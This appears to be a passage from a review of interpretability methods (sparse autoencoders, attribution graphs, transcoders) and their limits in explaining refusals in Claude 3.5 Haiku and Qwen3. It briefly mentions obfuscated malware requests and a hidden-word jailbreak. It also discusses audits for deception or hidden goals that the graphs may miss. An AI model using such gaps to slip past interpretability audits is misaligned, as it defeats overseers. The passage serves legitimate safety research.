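Even as a test of the refusal signal, Yeo and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate what the SAE contributed. They used the refusal direction to guide their choice of features, which could come from any layer. The classifier trained on raw activations used one layer, and its training labels marked only which requests were harmful. A fairer baseline would use a single number, the component of the activation along the refusal direction. If it did as well as the refusal features, the direction would account for their performance.

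Results on other subjects are mostly consistent with those of Smith and colleagues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE features on classification tasks that are difficult for ordinary methods. The features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard classifiers did not consistently improve performance. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether Gemma 2 distinguishes questions that have an answer from those that don't. Classifiers on the residual stream outperformed SAE features on familiar kinds of question, and the features transferred inconsistently to new kinds.

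An SAE calculates its features from the model's activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. When a classifier does better on the raw activations than on the features, the SAE's dictionary has probably lost some of the relevant information to the error term or spread it over too many features. A dictionary could miss much of what a model represents about harm and still contain several features that cause refusals.

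### How much of the model a graph captures

Error nodes in an attribution graph represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so researchers can measure how incomplete the graph is. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens instead of error nodes.

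The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because losses compound along a path. If every node received 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness would be 0.8, but only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ of the influence on a three-step path would trace back to the prompt.

| Transcoder, on one example prompt | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
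| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two transcoders explain almost the same share of each step, but the cross-layer transcoder has shorter paths and so fewer gaps. Pruning then leaves out more, and cutting the acronym graph from 55 nodes to 27 lowers its completeness from 0.70 to 0.58. Even a good graph therefore leaves a substantial part of the output unexplained before anyone simplifies it into a diagram.

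#### Testing the mechanism

The scores measure coverage, but a graph with full coverage could still get the steps wrong, for instance by merging steps that are separate in the model.

To test mechanisms more generally, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

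A correlation of 0.72 is good, but it probably overstates the graphs' faithfulness a little. The ablations covered three layers at a time, and constrained patching nearly forces the direct effects within those layers to agree with the graph. The measure also doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects, so it wouldn't detect a mistake about whether the refusal features promoted or suppressed a warning, which mattered a great deal in the bleach-and-ammonia graph.

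In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original 18-layer model, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). Their directions gradually became less similar in later layers, and the size of the replacement model's response could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement model holds the normalization denominators fixed, so it can't rescale its activations after a change as the original does.

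Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test, which is evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. Features for particular harms tend to come many layers before the refusal features they activate, so a graph of a refusal often relies on long-distance effects, where its predictions are least reliable. The interventions in published case studies support the broad order of the steps, but the strength of each link is much less certain.

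### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes are a particular problem for disguised requests, which are among the prompts safety researchers would most like to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled letters and capitals, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see refusal features at the start of the reply but not what had activated them. Anthropic ran into the same problem when it tried to explain why Claude refused a request written in spaced-out letters. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and conversations, so it is likely to do badly on text that looks like neither.

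Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of failure, in which the graph is correct but uninformative. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that Claude attended to the earlier one because it also followed "Aunt", which is the only interesting step. Likewise, in the hidden-word jailbreak, the experiments changed whether Claude refused only when its attention patterns could change.

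Inactive features are missing as well, including any backup features that would switch on after an ablation. Looking at many prompts at once doesn't solve this. Anthropic's global weights start from the fixed connection $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$, most of which never matter because the two features are never active on the same text. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the connection by a measure of how often the features occur together:

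$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations. But if feature $i$ always switches feature $j$ off, they are never active together, and the formula gives zero however strong the connection is. A feature that reliably prevented refusals could therefore be absent from both the graphs and the global weights.

#### Interventions at unusual strengths

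The bleach-and-ammonia and Michael Batkin experiments both set features to strengths far outside their normal range, which is common when researchers test a graph. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of one group of features hardly changed the output, but an intervention five times as strong did change it.

Ameisen and colleagues think that setting a feature to zero can fail to change the model's behavior because the features capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph shows their role correctly. Suppose a danger signal contributes 5 units towards refusal, and the dictionary's danger feature carries only 1 of them. Setting the feature to zero leaves 4 units, and the model still refuses. To cancel the whole signal, a researcher has to push the feature's contribution to −4.

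This is plausible, but as with other steering results, steering a feature strongly might change whether the model refuses even if that feature normally plays no part in refusal. The researchers also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which is a reasonable way to find an effect but makes the effect look bigger.

### From the graph to a readable account

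A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so most people read a simplified diagram with about a dozen boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior these diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but obvious, such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Those omissions are sensible for teaching, but they mean there is no measure of how complete the account of the bleach and ammonia example is.

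Feature labels can also be wrong. They are easiest to check in arithmetic, where researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled some of these features from examples of ordinary text, then found numerous mistakes when they looked at the full set of sums. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5.

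They expect the problem to be worse for refusal features, which come in dozens of slightly different kinds, with no complete set of cases to check them against. A box labelled "harmful request" may combine features from different layers that respond to different things, such as a dangerous subject and a user who wants help with it. The diagram could then have every arrow right but miss the distinction that decides whether the model refuses.

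### Adding attention and better controls

Researchers have made the most progress on attention. Kamath and colleagues can split an attention score between pairs of features because each token's activation is a sum of features, apart from the error term:

$$\text{score}(q, k) \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

$q$ is the token that attends, $k$ is the token it attends to, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ encodes what the head has learned to match. The researchers also add these interactions to attribution graphs. The drawback is the number of terms, because 200 active features at each token produce 40,000 feature pairs for every head, and several heads may share one function.

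*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few simple components in the space where an attention head compares queries with keys. In large language models, it finds components for categories of meaning and for binding (keeping track of what belongs with what). Claude's failure to connect the user's verb with the decoded word might be a binding failure, so the method could be worth trying on that jailbreak.

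According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built Complete Replacement Models, which cover attention as well as the MLP layers, and users can generate graphs with them for Qwen3-1.7B. This should help with cases like Aunt Sally. The graphs will still contain error nodes, though, and a replacement model that covers more of the original can introduce errors in more places.

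Better controls are possible with existing kinds of graph. In their study of planning in Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen compared the features for an upcoming noun with random features active at the same position, which avoids the main weakness of Yeo and colleagues' control. Setting random features to zero occasionally hurt the model's choice between "a" and "an". But when the model had chosen wrongly, multiplying random features never helped, while multiplying the upcoming noun's features by five greatly improved its performance on nouns that need "an".

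They also checked whether the planning features worked through later features, as the graphs indicated, or affected the output directly. When they froze the other features, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must have passed through them. The same two checks would suit refusal well. If a harm feature still stopped the model from answering when all the later features were frozen, that would contradict the claim that harm features act through refusal features.

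The same study suggests that a circuit found in Claude may not exist in other models. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyming word in advance and composed the line to fit it. The Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance too, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the models built the rest of the line around it. Other models may likewise share only some steps of Claude's refusal circuit.

### Using graphs for safety audits

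Developers would like to inspect a model's internal steps for deception or hidden goals before releasing it. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready their method is for this. Their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They say the method might catch some problems by luck, but there is "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation. If an audit found nothing, they would become only slightly more confident that the model was safe.

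Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and an audit would find it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%$$

If the audit could find the mechanism 90% of the time, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 1.1%.

A graph that suggests a fault in the model is more useful than one that doesn't, because it gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test. When a graph led Anthropic's researchers to doubt Claude's refusal of the spaced-out request, they could confirm the fault by changing one word in the prompt, without having to trust the graph.
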